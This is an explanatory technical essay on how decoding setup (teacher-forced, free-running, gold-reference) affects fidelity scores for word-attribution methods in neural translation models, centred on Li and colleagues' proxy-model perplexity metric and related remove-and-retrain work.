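# Evaluating explanation fidelity in sequence-to-sequence models under teacher-forced, free-running and gold-reference decoding

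## What is being scored: prefixes, labels and explanations

Explanation fidelity, often called faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation of a model's output matches the model's own behaviour. In sequence-to-sequence models, the neural networks that translate or summarise text, an explanation is usually a set of scores for how much each input word contributed to each output word. An explanation method, also called an attribution method, produces these scores. Researchers compare explanation methods by their fidelity scores, but in these models the fidelity score also depends on how the test is set up. The model produces its output one word at a time, and every word depends on the words before it. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether those earlier words come from a human translator or from the model, and whose next word counts as the right answer.

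### One translation, word by word

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a paper about a software library for explaining text generators, work through a short example. They gave the sentence "The teacher loses her job" to M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, which produced the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan". The output contains a mistake, since *zijn* means "his" and the correct word was *haar*. The model took five steps to get there. At each step it computed a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the words that ended up in the translation had probabilities of 0.69, 0.28, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.29. Their product, about 0.013, is the probability of the Dutch sentence given the English one (ignoring the marker that ends a sentence). In general form:

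$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ is the output, $y_t$ is the output word at position $t$, and the prefix $y_{<t}$ is all the output words before that position. So the 0.65 for *zijn* is its probability given the English sentence and the prefix "De leraar verliest", and a different prefix could change that probability. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Models actually work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.

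A translation model learns these probabilities from pairs of source sentences and human translations, the references. Training raises the probability of each reference, and in the formula above, every factor of that probability has reference words in its prefix. The model therefore receives the reference prefix at every step, whatever it would have produced itself. This is called teacher forcing, which Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the French sentence "Ils regardent." The decoder, the half of the network that produces the output, receives a start marker, "Ils", "regardent" and the full stop. The training labels are the same sequence shifted by one place: "Ils", "regardent", the full stop and an end marker.

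When someone runs the model on a new sentence, no reference exists, so the model has only its own earlier output as a prefix. The literature calls this mode free running. The simplest way to choose words in this mode is greedy decoding, which appends the most probable word to the prefix at each step. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence. Dive into Deep Learning's *Beam Search* gives an example with a vocabulary of A, B, C and an end marker. Greedy decoding outputs A, B, C and the end marker, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Taking C at the second step, with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4 for B, leads to more probable continuations and a higher total of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054. Beam search keeps the *k* best partial outputs at every step and extends all of them, so it finds some of the more probable sequences that greedy decoding misses. A word in its output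 need not have been the model's top choice at that position, which matters for scoring.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on reference prefixes and running it on prefixes it generated itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They worried that an early error puts the model in a context unlike any it met in training, which leads to more errors. The definition leaves the size of this effect open. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, complained that researchers often use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, when teacher forcing is at most the cause of exposure bias. Schmidt also thought that generated prefixes matter less in tasks like translation, where the source sentence constrains what comes next.

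### What an explanation method returns

An explanation method returns one score per input word for a classifier, but a matrix with one column per output word for a text generator. Sarti and colleagues note that a generator's inputs also include the prefix, because earlier output words influence later ones. They computed such a matrix for the Dutch translation with a gradient-based method, which measures how sensitive an output is to each input and weights that by the input's value. In the column for *zijn*, the English word "her" scores 0.21, "job" 0.10, "loses" 0.07, and "The" and "teacher" 0.03 each. In the prefix, *verliest* ("loses") scores 0.18, *leraar* ("male teacher") 0.13 and *De* 0.06. Sarti and colleagues took the low score for "teacher" and the higher one for *leraar* as a hint that a bias towards masculine forms caused the wrong pronoun.

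A column of scores always belongs to some particular output word, the explained token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, make this explicit by writing an explanation method as a function $\phi(w; y, c_t)$. It scores a word $w$ for its relevance to the explained token $y$ in the context $c_t$, meaning the source sentence and the prefix together. One method that they test, prediction difference, makes the role of $y$ easy to see:

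$$\phi_{\text{PD}}(w) = P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t^{-w})$$

Here $c_t^{-w}$ is the context after the evaluator has replaced the numerical representation of $w$ with zeros, and the score is the resulting drop in the probability of $y$. If $y$ is *haar* instead of *zijn*, all the scores may change. Scores from gradient methods may also change, because these methods differentiate the probability of $y$. Attention scores don't depend on $y$. They are the weights that the network places on each word while building the state from which it predicts, so for a fixed source and prefix they are the same whichever word is being explained.

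An evaluator can explain words that the model did not choose. The Inseq library accepts any text that a user supplies and computes scores for it step by step, although Sarti and colleagues caution users about texts very unlike what the model would produce naturally. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains a whole output at once, giving each input word one score for the summed log-probability of all the output's tokens. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed separate scores for the human reference and the explained model's own translation.

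A bilingual reader may well find the high score for "her" plausible, since a possessive pronoun ought to come from that word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They regard a plausible but unfaithful one as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction about reoffending and believes the accompanying explanation.

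Two of their guidelines apply directly to translation. The first is that people should not judge fidelity, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. The second is that a fidelity test should not use human gold labels, because an explanation has to work for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and gold labels reflect a human view of what the model should have done.

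### The prefix, the explained token and the scored label

A fidelity test checks an explanation's word scores against the model. Li and colleagues keep the highest-scoring words and train a second model, called the proxy model, to predict the explained model's output from those words alone. Other evaluators delete the highest-scoring words and measure how far the probability of an output word falls. In both cases, the evaluator has to choose where the prefix comes from, which token the method explains, and which word the metric tests for, called the scored label.

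Li and colleagues use three arrangements, which they call Teacher Forcing Decode, Real-Decode and Golden-Data. The names teacher-forced, free-running and gold-reference describe them more directly. An example from *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) shows how they differ. The reference is "We should comply with the rule", and an equally good translation is "We should abide by the rule". Suppose the model produces the "abide" version under greedy decoding, but would rank "with" first after "We should comply". The last two columns of the table give the prefix and the scored label.

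| Condition | Prefix comes from | Explained token | Scored label | Third word | Fourth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced | Reference | Model's top prediction | Model's top prediction | We should → **abide** | We should comply → **with** |
| Free-running | Model's own output | Model's output word | Model's output word | We should → **abide** | We should abide → **by** |
| Gold-reference | Reference | Model's top prediction or the reference word | Reference word | We should → **comply** | We should comply → **with** |

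The explained token in the gold-reference row is uncertain. Li and colleagues generally define the selected words as those most relevant to the model's top prediction. Under that definition, the explained token at the third position would be "abide", even though the scored label is "comply". They do not confirm that they used this definition in the gold-reference test, and an evaluator could just as well explain "comply".

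The teacher-forced and gold-reference conditions use the same prefixes. At the third position, the model receives "We should" in both conditions and computes the same probabilities. Only the label differs, and at the fourth position the labels are also the same because the model's prediction matches the reference. Exposure bias therefore cannot explain a gap between a teacher-forced score and a gold-reference score, because the prefixes are human text in both conditions.

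The Dutch pronoun example shows how changing the label affects the score. Suppose the reference has the same first three words as the model's output, followed by *haar* ("her"). An evaluator explaining the model's token *zijn* ("his") keeps the single best word from each of the source and target sides, and gets "her" and *verliest* ("loses"). If *zijn* is the label, the proxy model has to predict it from those two words. It will probably do badly, which is fair because the words don't account for the model's mistake. If *haar* is the label, the same two words probably do very well. The explanation then gets credit for pointing to what a competent translator would have used, which is the drift towards plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. Their guideline applies to labels, not to reference prefixes. What a model predicts after a human-written prefix is still the model's own behaviour,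 though it may be behaviour that no user of the system ever sees.

Switching from teacher-forced to free-running decoding changes the prefix. Under greedy decoding, the rule for choosing the label stays the same, because each output word is the model's top prediction given the words before it. The two conditions differ only after the first word on which the model and the reference disagree. A different prefix can also change the label, as when "with" becomes "by" in the table. A difference between the two scores can therefore come from prefixes unlike those in training or from a different mix of words to predict.

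Beam search complicates this because the output word may not be the model's top prediction. In the A, B, C example, the better sequence has C as its second word, while the model's top prediction there is B. An evaluator who selects words to explain the top prediction and then scores the output word would be explaining B and scoring C. Anyone reporting a free-running score under beam search has to say which of the two words they explained.

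A fourth arrangement would pair a model prefix with a reference label. Some training schemes use it, but Ranzato and colleagues show why it makes a poor test. Once the model's text and the reference are misaligned, words at the same position are no longer comparable. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the fifth reference word is "walk", so the next label is "walk" again. *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (Dou and Gales, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the reference is "thank you for listening", the model begins with "thanks", and the next label is "you".

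### What "teacher-forced" leaves open

In the teacher-forced condition, the reference supplies only the prefix. The scored label is the model's own top prediction, which can differ from the reference word. Readers who know teacher forcing from training are likely to assume that the label is the reference word, because in training the reference supplies both the prefix and the label. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses separate terms for the network's input words and target words, but notes that both refer to the same sequence. Lamb and colleagues call the log-likelihood of the reference the usual teacher-forced criterion, though in the table's terms it is a gold-reference quantity.

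Recent papers differ in what they mean by "teacher-forced". *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes teacher-forcing generation as feeding in the correct answer and reading out the tokens the model predicts at each position in a single pass, which matches the teacher-forced condition here. *Attention Forcing for Sequence-to-sequence Model Training* (2019) also uses separate symbols for the reference, the teacher-forced output and the free-running output. In research on decoding text from brain recordings, by contrast, "teacher-forced evaluation" usually means both supplying the reference as the prefix and checking predictions against it. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) criticises this practice for producing optimistic token-level scores, and cites work in which some systems did about as well on random noise as on real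 recordings.

*The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of arithmetic in small language models, uses "teacher-forcing fidelity" differently, to mean how often a model gives the expected answer when its prefix is a correct chain of reasoning it generated earlier. This measures the model's accuracy and involves no explanation method.

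## Training a proxy model to score explanations

If an explanation has picked out the words behind a prediction, those words alone should be enough to guess the prediction. In 2020 Li and colleagues turned this idea into a fidelity metric for translation, in which a proxy model is trained to predict the translation model's output from only those words. The better the proxy predicts on new sentences, the higher the explanation method scores.

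### From word scores to a perplexity

In the context $c_t$ (the source sentence and the prefix), the explained model's top prediction is

$$f(c_t) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid c_t)$$

The explanation method $\phi$ takes $f(c_t)$ as the explained token, and the evaluator keeps the $k$ best words from the source $x$ and the $k$ best from the prefix $y_{<t}$:

$$W_\phi^k(c_t) = \underset{w \in x}{\text{top-}k}\; \phi(w; f(c_t), c_t) \;\cup\; \underset{w \in y_{<t}}{\text{top-}k}\; \phi(w; f(c_t), c_t)$$

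With $k=1$, the selected words in the Dutch example are "her" and *verliest* ("loses"). Li and colleagues call the selected words and their label a generalised translation rule. Older statistical translation systems had similar word-to-word rules, and the prefix word here partly fills the role of the language model in those systems.

A proxy $Q$ with parameters $\theta$ gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, using the selected words alone. Write $q_t$ for the probability that it gives to the explained model's choice:

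$$q_t = Q\left(f(c_t) \mid W_\phi^k(c_t); \theta\right)$$

The loss at that position is $-\log q_t$, and the ideal metric is the lowest average loss that any proxy could reach:

$$\min_{Q} \min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{c_t}[-\log q_t]$$

The loss is near zero when the proxy gives the explained model's choice a probability near one, so lower is better. The loss uses only the explained model's top choice, so a prediction that was barely more probable than the alternatives weighs as much as one with a probability near one. Li and colleagues mention comparing the two models' full distributions instead, but they avoided this because storing the distributions takes extra GPU memory.

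The inner minimum is ordinary training. The outer one ranges over all possible proxies, because a high loss can have two causes. The selected words may carry little information about the prediction, or the proxy may be too weak to use them, and only the first is the explanation method's fault. A standard identity separates the two. Writing $p$ for the true distribution of the model's choice given the selected words,

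$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_t] = H\left(f(c_t) \mid W_\phi^k(c_t)\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel Q)\right]$$

The last term is the proxy's own error. It is zero for a perfect proxy, which leaves only the conditional entropy $H$, the uncertainty about the model's choice given the selected words. So the ideal metric measures how much information the selected words carry about the choice, regardless of how the explained model used them.

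*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) presents a metric mainly for text classifiers. An explainer passes a few words to a "layperson" model, and the score is the fraction of cases in which the layperson reproduces the classifier's prediction. Treviso and Martins chose a simple linear model as the layperson because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. Li and colleagues, by contrast, consider a powerful proxy an advantage, since it can only recover what the selected words contain. The two metrics can disagree about an explanation whose information is present but hard to extract.

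Nobody can compute the ideal minimum, because the true distribution of contexts is unknown and the set of possible proxies has no limit. Li and colleagues deal with the first problem by fitting the proxy on a training corpus and then measuring its loss on held-out sentences. The fitting step is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\langle x, y \rangle \in D_{\text{train}}} \sum_{c_t} -\log q_t$$

For the second problem they restrict the search to a small family $\mathcal{Q}$ of proxies:

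$$\min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{c_t}[-\log q_t]$$

The family has three proxy models. The feedforward proxy passes the selected words through a three-layer fully connected network. The recurrent proxy processes them with a bidirectional LSTM and takes a weighted sum of the outputs. The self-attention proxy also ends in a weighted sum, but computes its word representations with Transformer-style layers. Restricting the proxy to this family can't lower the best achievable loss, so apart from sampling error the measured loss is an upper bound on the ideal one.

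The whole procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper, runs as follows:

1. Run the explained model over the training and test corpora with reference prefixes. At every position, record its top prediction and the words that the explanation method selects.
2. Fit each of the three proxies on the training records.
3. For each fitted proxy, average the loss over the test records and take the exponential, which gives the perplexity.
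4. Report the lowest of the three perplexities.

Step 4 selects the best candidate using the test set, which inflates its score slightly. The effect is probably negligible because there were only three candidates and they scored almost the same.

### The four explanation methods

Li and colleagues tested four explanation methods. In the formulas below, $y$ is the explained token and $w$ is a context word or its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network. The gradient $g(w,y) = \partial P(y \mid c_t) / \partial w$ is the rate at which the probability of $y$ changes as the embedding changes.

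| Method | Score $\phi(w; y, c_t)$ | What makes a word score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $\alpha(q, v_w)$ | The network puts a large weight on the word |
| Gradient norm | $\lVert g(w,y) \rVert_1$ | Small changes to the embedding, in whatever direction, change the probability a lot |
| Weighted gradient | $g(w,y)^\top w$ | The embedding points in a direction that raises the probability |
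| Prediction difference | $P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t^{-w})$ | The probability falls when zeros replace the embedding |

The attention weight compares a query vector $q$, which represents the state of the decoder, with a vector $v_i$ for each word:

$$\alpha(q, v_i) = \frac{\exp(e(q, v_i))}{\sum_j \exp(e(q, v_j))}$$

where $e$ is a similarity function. The Transformer has one set of these weights for the source and another for the prefix. Reading them as an explanation goes back to *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which introduced attention for translation and presented the weights as a way to see which source positions mattered for each output word. One of its examples is the French translation of "the man". To choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*, the model has to look at the noun as well as the article, and the weights covered both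 words.

The two gradient methods use the same vector but treat signs differently. The norm adds up absolute values, while the weighted gradient can be negative, so a word with a large negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking. Both methods need a separate gradient for every output word, whereas training needs only one per sentence, so they require a lot of computation on large corpora. Prediction difference runs the model again for each context word it removes.

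### Results in the teacher-forced condition

The main experiments used a German–English corpus of 167,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT, a series of translation evaluations. The explained models were small: a Transformer with two layers and an older recurrent network with one. Li and colleagues trained and tested the proxies in the teacher-forced condition, and only afterwards applied them to free-running and gold-reference data. With $k=1$, the perplexities for the Transformer were:

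| Proxy | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 5.8 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 131.2 |
| Recurrent | 5.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 126.7 |
| Self-attention | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |

A perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy assigned the explained model's predicted word a geometric mean probability of about 0.18, using one source word and one prefix word, with a vocabulary of 8,876. The corresponding probability is 0.07 for attention and below 0.01 for the weighted gradient. The choice of proxy matters much less than the choice of explanation method. All three proxies rank the explanation methods in the same order, and their perplexities for the best three methods differ by about 6% at most.

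The order was the same for the recurrent translation model, with best perplexities of 6.5 for prediction difference, 7.8 for gradient norm and 154.9 for weighted gradient. Li and colleagues left attention out of this comparison because the model has no attention over the prefix. The order also held for the Transformer on Chinese–English and French–English. In the order of the table, the perplexities were 10.8, 19, 30.8 and 180.9 on Chinese–English with the self-attention proxy, and 4.6, 8.7, 12.1 and 155.4 on French–English.

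Raising $k$ lowered every perplexity but did not change the ranking of the methods. For the best three methods, most of the gain came by $k=2$, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that these methods explain the model well with only a few words. A large $k$ would make a poor test because every selection approaches the full context as $k$ grows, which makes the explanation methods harder to tell apart.

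To explain why prediction difference performed best, Li and colleagues conjectured that a good explanation method finds patterns that recur across sentences, and they counted the distinct rules that each method extracted from the German–English data. Prediction difference produced 1.62 million, of which 1.25 million (77%) occurred only once. Gradient norm produced 1.89 million, attention 1.97 million and weighted gradient 2.62 million, 90% of which occurred only once. Ranking the methods by number of rules gives the same order as ranking them by perplexity. But the count can't be the whole explanation, because a method that always selected "the" and a comma would also produce very few distinct rules, and its selections would be useless for prediction. The proxy benefits when the same selected words repeatedly lead to the same output word.

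The larger tests used corpora from WMT, another series of translation evaluations, with between 4.5 and 40.8 million sentence pairs. Extracting rules from all of them would have been impractical, so Li and colleagues first tried samples of up to 2 million Chinese–English pairs to see how much data the proxy needed. The explanation methods ranked in the same order at every sample size, and the perplexities barely improved between 1 and 2 million pairs, so the remaining tests used 1 million. The self-attention proxy again ranked prediction difference first, then gradient norm, attention and weighted gradient, on all three language pairs.

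### Masking the translation model's own input

A test without the proxy model would take less computation because it needs no training. The evaluator masks every context word that the explanation method did not select, gives the result to the translation model itself, and records the probability of the model's original choice. Earlier researchers had evaluated explanations of text classifiers in a similar way, and Li and colleagues included this test as a baseline.

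On German–English with the Transformer, the masked translation model had a perplexity of 54.3 for prediction difference, compared with 5.5 for the self-attention proxy. Both models used the same selected words and labels, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the difference between the models. The masked model's perplexity was 193.4 for gradient norm, 196.9 for attention and 13,400 for weighted gradient. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 8,876, so with weighted gradient the masked model assigned its own earlier predictions less probability than chance.

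The translation model was trained only on complete contexts, so a sentence missing nearly all its words is unlike anything in its training data. When its probability for *zijn* falls, the selected words may not support *zijn*, or the model may be unable to handle such incomplete input, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. This mismatch doesn't depend on the decoding condition. Both tests used human-written prefixes and the model's top predictions as labels, so exposure bias isn't a factor. Anyone comparing decoding conditions has to rule out the mismatch first, since a change in score could otherwise come from how a particular prefix interacts with the masking.

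The masked model's rankings were also unstable. On the IWSLT Chinese–English task, Li and colleagues drew a thousand random test sets with replacement and counted how often the explanation methods kept their order. With the masked model, they did so in 53.0% of samples 1% the size of the full test set, and in only 75.4% of samples as large as the full set. With the trained proxies, they did so in at least 97.1% of the smallest samples and in all samples of 5% or more. The masked model's rankings are probably less stable because its losses vary much more from sentence to sentence. Close scores don't seem to explain the difference, since for the Transformer on this task, the perplexity of attention is about 1.5 times that of gradient norm under the masked model and about 1.6 times under the self-attention proxy.

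On two of the three WMT tasks the order itself changed:

| WMT task | Scored by | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Masked model | 165.3 | 435.2 | 336.4 | 1,615.5 |
| | Trained proxy | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| German–English | Masked model | 1,118.2 | 2,827.7 | 1,862.3 | 6,678.1 |
| | Trained proxy | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
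| French–English | Masked model | 1,646.6 | 2,810.2 | 4,271.0 | 6,703.8 |
| | Trained proxy | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

The proxy and the masked model rank gradient norm and attention in opposite orders on Chinese–English and German–English. Li and colleagues trusted the proxy here because it had lower perplexity, which fits their definition of the metric as a minimum. The disagreement is limited, though, since both models pick the same best and worst methods in every task.

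Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model never learned what to do with inputs whose words have been replaced, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. They accept that for one particular trained model there is, in a sense, no ambiguity, because replacing the words changed the prediction. As an example, they imagine a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words. If the evaluator replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training, the classifier's output is arbitrary, and the explanation score depends on it.

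Their experiments with text classifiers also showed that how words are removed matters. On one sentiment dataset, replacing words with zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the mask symbol. This bears on prediction difference, which also replaces words with zeros, but only one at a time, a much milder change than masking nearly everything. Prediction difference still ranked first throughout when scored with the trained proxies, which never receive the zeroed inputs. If the zeros had made its scores meaningless, the proxies would have performed poorly on its selections.

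### Remove-and-retrain in image models

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had already applied the same remedy to the same problem in image classifiers, using a method called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The evaluator replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the explanation method has identified the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall steeply.

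They showed why retraining is needed by removing random pixels from images in ImageNet, a standard image collection. A classifier with 76.68% accuracy on clean images fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. So most of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues made the same point with an artificial dataset in which they knew that only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed useless features, so the ranking looked reasonable. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12, or 75% of the features. Simple gradients and two common refinements also seemed to work without retraining, but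 under ROAR they did no better than a random ranking, and often worse.

Li and colleagues' tables include no such random ranking, so they show which of the four methods is best but not whether the weighted gradient, with perplexities above 100, beats words picked at random. The weighted gradient may do poorly because it ranks words with large negative scores last, and those words may matter. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the scores, which discards their sign, improved all of the simple methods. The gradient norm, which ignores sign too, does far better than the weighted gradient, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

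Li and colleagues' metric keeps the top-ranked words, whereas ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels. Hooker and colleagues also ran a version of ROAR that keeps them, and found that a method can do well on one version and badly on the other. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, did well when they kept its top 10% of pixels. The retrained classifier reached 70.38% accuracy, against 63.60% for random pixels. But when they removed its top 90%, accuracy was still 68.20%, against 63.53% for random removal, so the method was worse than random at finding the pixels the classifier needed. One of the methods that did best under removal was no better than random when they kept its top 10%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that keeping is the easier test and separates methods poorly. Li and colleagues' metric did separate methods, with perplexities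 from 5.5 to 119.5, but it rewards words that are enough to predict the output even if they aren't necessary.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted remove-and-retrain to text, removing the words ranked most important in repeated rounds. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, they found that an explanation method's fidelity depends on both the model and the task. Li and colleagues found the same ranking of methods in every setting they tested, but all their tasks were translation into English.

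### What a retrained model may have learned for itself

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it introduces a different model, which may learn regularities that the explained model never used. Hooker and colleagues concede that the model they evaluate is not the one they explained, though it has the same architecture. A translation proxy differs even more from the original because it learns from a few selected words rather than whole sentences.

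In the Dutch example, suppose the model chose the last word, *baan* ("job"), because of the English word "job", but a faulty explanation method selects "loses" from the source and *zijn* ("his") from the prefix. People often lose their jobs, so a proxy with enough training data could predict *baan* fairly well from those two words. The faulty method would then score higher than it should. A correct selection that included "job" would presumably score better still, but the difference between the two scores would understate the error.

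Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the score maps of several image explanation methods, using filters that had no access to the image or the model. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with the other. The shape of the deleted area can strongly affect the result, even when the deletion doesn't depend on the model. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 62% after deleting random scattered pixels covering 90% of the image, but 5% after deleting one random rectangle of the same area.

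They also give a minimal proof that a better ROAR score need not mean more information about the model. An input has two random bits, and the correct label is always the first. If a map correctly points to whichever bit the model relies on, ROAR removes the first bit in some cases and the second in others. A map that always points to the first bit is the same for every model, but it gets a better score because removing that bit always destroys the information about the label.

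Li and colleagues can answer this case well, because their proxy learns the explained model's own predictions, whereas ROAR's retrained classifier learns the correct labels. If the model relies on the second bit, its predictions follow the second bit, and a map that always names the first will do badly. Likewise, where a translation model departs from ordinary usage, for example by making a mistake, a proxy can't succeed by knowing what a good translator would have written. They can add that their metric doesn't assume the proxy works like the translation model. Every explanation method gets the same proxy architectures and corpus, so whatever the proxies learn about language in general is available to every method, and differences in the scores must come from the selected words.

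The reply is weaker where the model and ordinary usage agree, which in a competent translation system is most of the time. In those cases, many different sets of words can predict the model's choice, including sets selected without using the model. For example, a rule that always selects the last word of the prefix and the likeliest dictionary match in the source might score well. Li and colleagues did not report such a control, which would show how much of a perplexity of 5.5 reflects knowledge of the model. Their results support the claim that the words chosen by prediction difference carry a lot of information about the model's choice, but are weaker evidence that the model relied on those words.

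A selection can also reveal the answer through a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an explanation method that selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, from which a second network identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel doesn't show what a digit looks like, but the two networks had trained together, and the pixel's position had become a signal for the digit. A model retrained on such selections can learn the code as well. None of the four methods that Li and colleagues tested trains together with a proxy, so there is no training pressure on them to develop a code, but an evaluator who used the metric on a learned explanation method would have to check for one.

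Jethani and colleagues address this by training one evaluating model on random subsets of the input, so that it is never exposed to the patterns of any particular explanation method. In translation, this would mean training a single proxy on random selections of words and using it for every method. This would also save computation, but Hase and colleagues object that a separate evaluator may still fail to reflect the model that does the task. They prefer to change the explained model itself, by adding copies of its training examples with most of the words removed. This made their classifiers up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on masked inputs and reduced their accuracy on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points.

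Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a similar method with a different mix of masked and unmasked inputs. They masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch. They also added a statistical test of whether the masked inputs are in-distribution for the model. They object to retraining because it takes a lot of computation, measures a different model and leaks the correct label. The objection about leakage applies to ROAR, but not to a proxy that learns the model's own predictions.

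Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs. When they score explanations, they never remove a larger share of the input than they masked during fine-tuning. To test the metric, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation method, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics, including ROAR.

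These alternatives all come from work on classifiers, which produce one label per input. Adapting them to translation means deciding how to mask the prefix as well as the source. Fine-tuning the translation model on masked text may also change its translations, along with the behaviour to be explained.

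## Moving the trained metric to the other two conditions

To find out how robust their metric was, Li and colleagues took the proxies they had fitted on teacher-forced data and tested them on free-running and gold-reference data, without retraining them. They did this for one language pair, German–English, with the two-layer Transformer as the explained model. The perplexities were:

| Explanation method | Teacher-forced | Free-running | Gold-reference |
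|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 4.7 | 23.3 |
| Gradient norm | 10.7 | 8.2 | 42.0 |
| Attention | 13.8 | 11.5 | 57.1 |
| Weighted gradient | 119.5 | 115.0 | 223.4 |

The teacher-forced column repeats the main result for this task, with $k=1$.

The methods rank the same in all three columns, but their scores differ. Free running lowered every perplexity. This surprised Li and colleagues, because the proxies had been trained on teacher-forced data and should have performed best on it. They suggested that a translation model tends to output common words when it runs freely, and these are easier to predict. Gold labels raised every perplexity, by a factor of about four for the best three methods. Li and colleagues attributed this to the mismatch between training and testing.

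The explanation methods, the explained model and the proxies were the same throughout, so the differences in score come from the test condition. Free running makes a method look more faithful than the matched test does, and gold labels make it look less faithful. Comparing scores from two papers that used different conditions could therefore easily mislead. For example, prediction difference has a perplexity of 23.3 with gold labels, which looks worse than attention's 13.8 under teacher forcing, although prediction difference beats attention whenever the condition is the same for both.

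The evidence is from 2020 and fairly limited. Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on Chinese–English or French–English, or with the recurrent translation model, and they give no confidence intervals. Their resampling test used only Chinese–English data. They don't say whether the free-running translations came from greedy decoding or beam search. The gold-label increases are probably too large to be sampling error, but the weighted gradient's free-running improvement, from 119.5 to 115.0, could well be noise.

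### The same scores in nats

The gold labels hurt the weighted gradient least in relative terms, even though its raw perplexity rose most, so raw perplexities are misleading for comparing the methods. The weighted gradient's perplexity rose by 103.9 but less than doubled, while that of prediction difference rose by 17.8 and grew 4.2 times.

The same change in loss produces a bigger change in perplexity when the perplexity is already high. Taking the natural logarithm of the perplexity recovers the average loss, in units called nats. If one score is a nat higher than another, the proxy gave the labels about 2.7 times less probability, as a geometric mean. Here are the same results in nats, with the change from the teacher-forced score in the last two columns:

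| Explanation method | Teacher-forced | Free-running | Gold-reference | Change, free-running | Change, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 1.70 | 1.55 | 3.15 | −0.16 | +1.44 |
| Gradient norm | 2.37 | 2.10 | 3.74 | −0.27 | +1.37 |
| Attention | 2.62 | 2.44 | 4.04 | −0.18 | +1.42 |
| Weighted gradient | 4.78 | 4.74 | 5.41 | −0.04 | +0.63 |

Switching to gold labels adds a roughly constant 1.4 nats for the best three methods. It doesn't separate attention from prediction difference any better, since attention trails by 0.92 nats under teacher forcing, 0.89 in free running and 0.90 with gold labels. This holds even though the gap in perplexity points is much larger with gold labels, at 33.8 compared with 8.3 under teacher forcing and 6.8 in free running.

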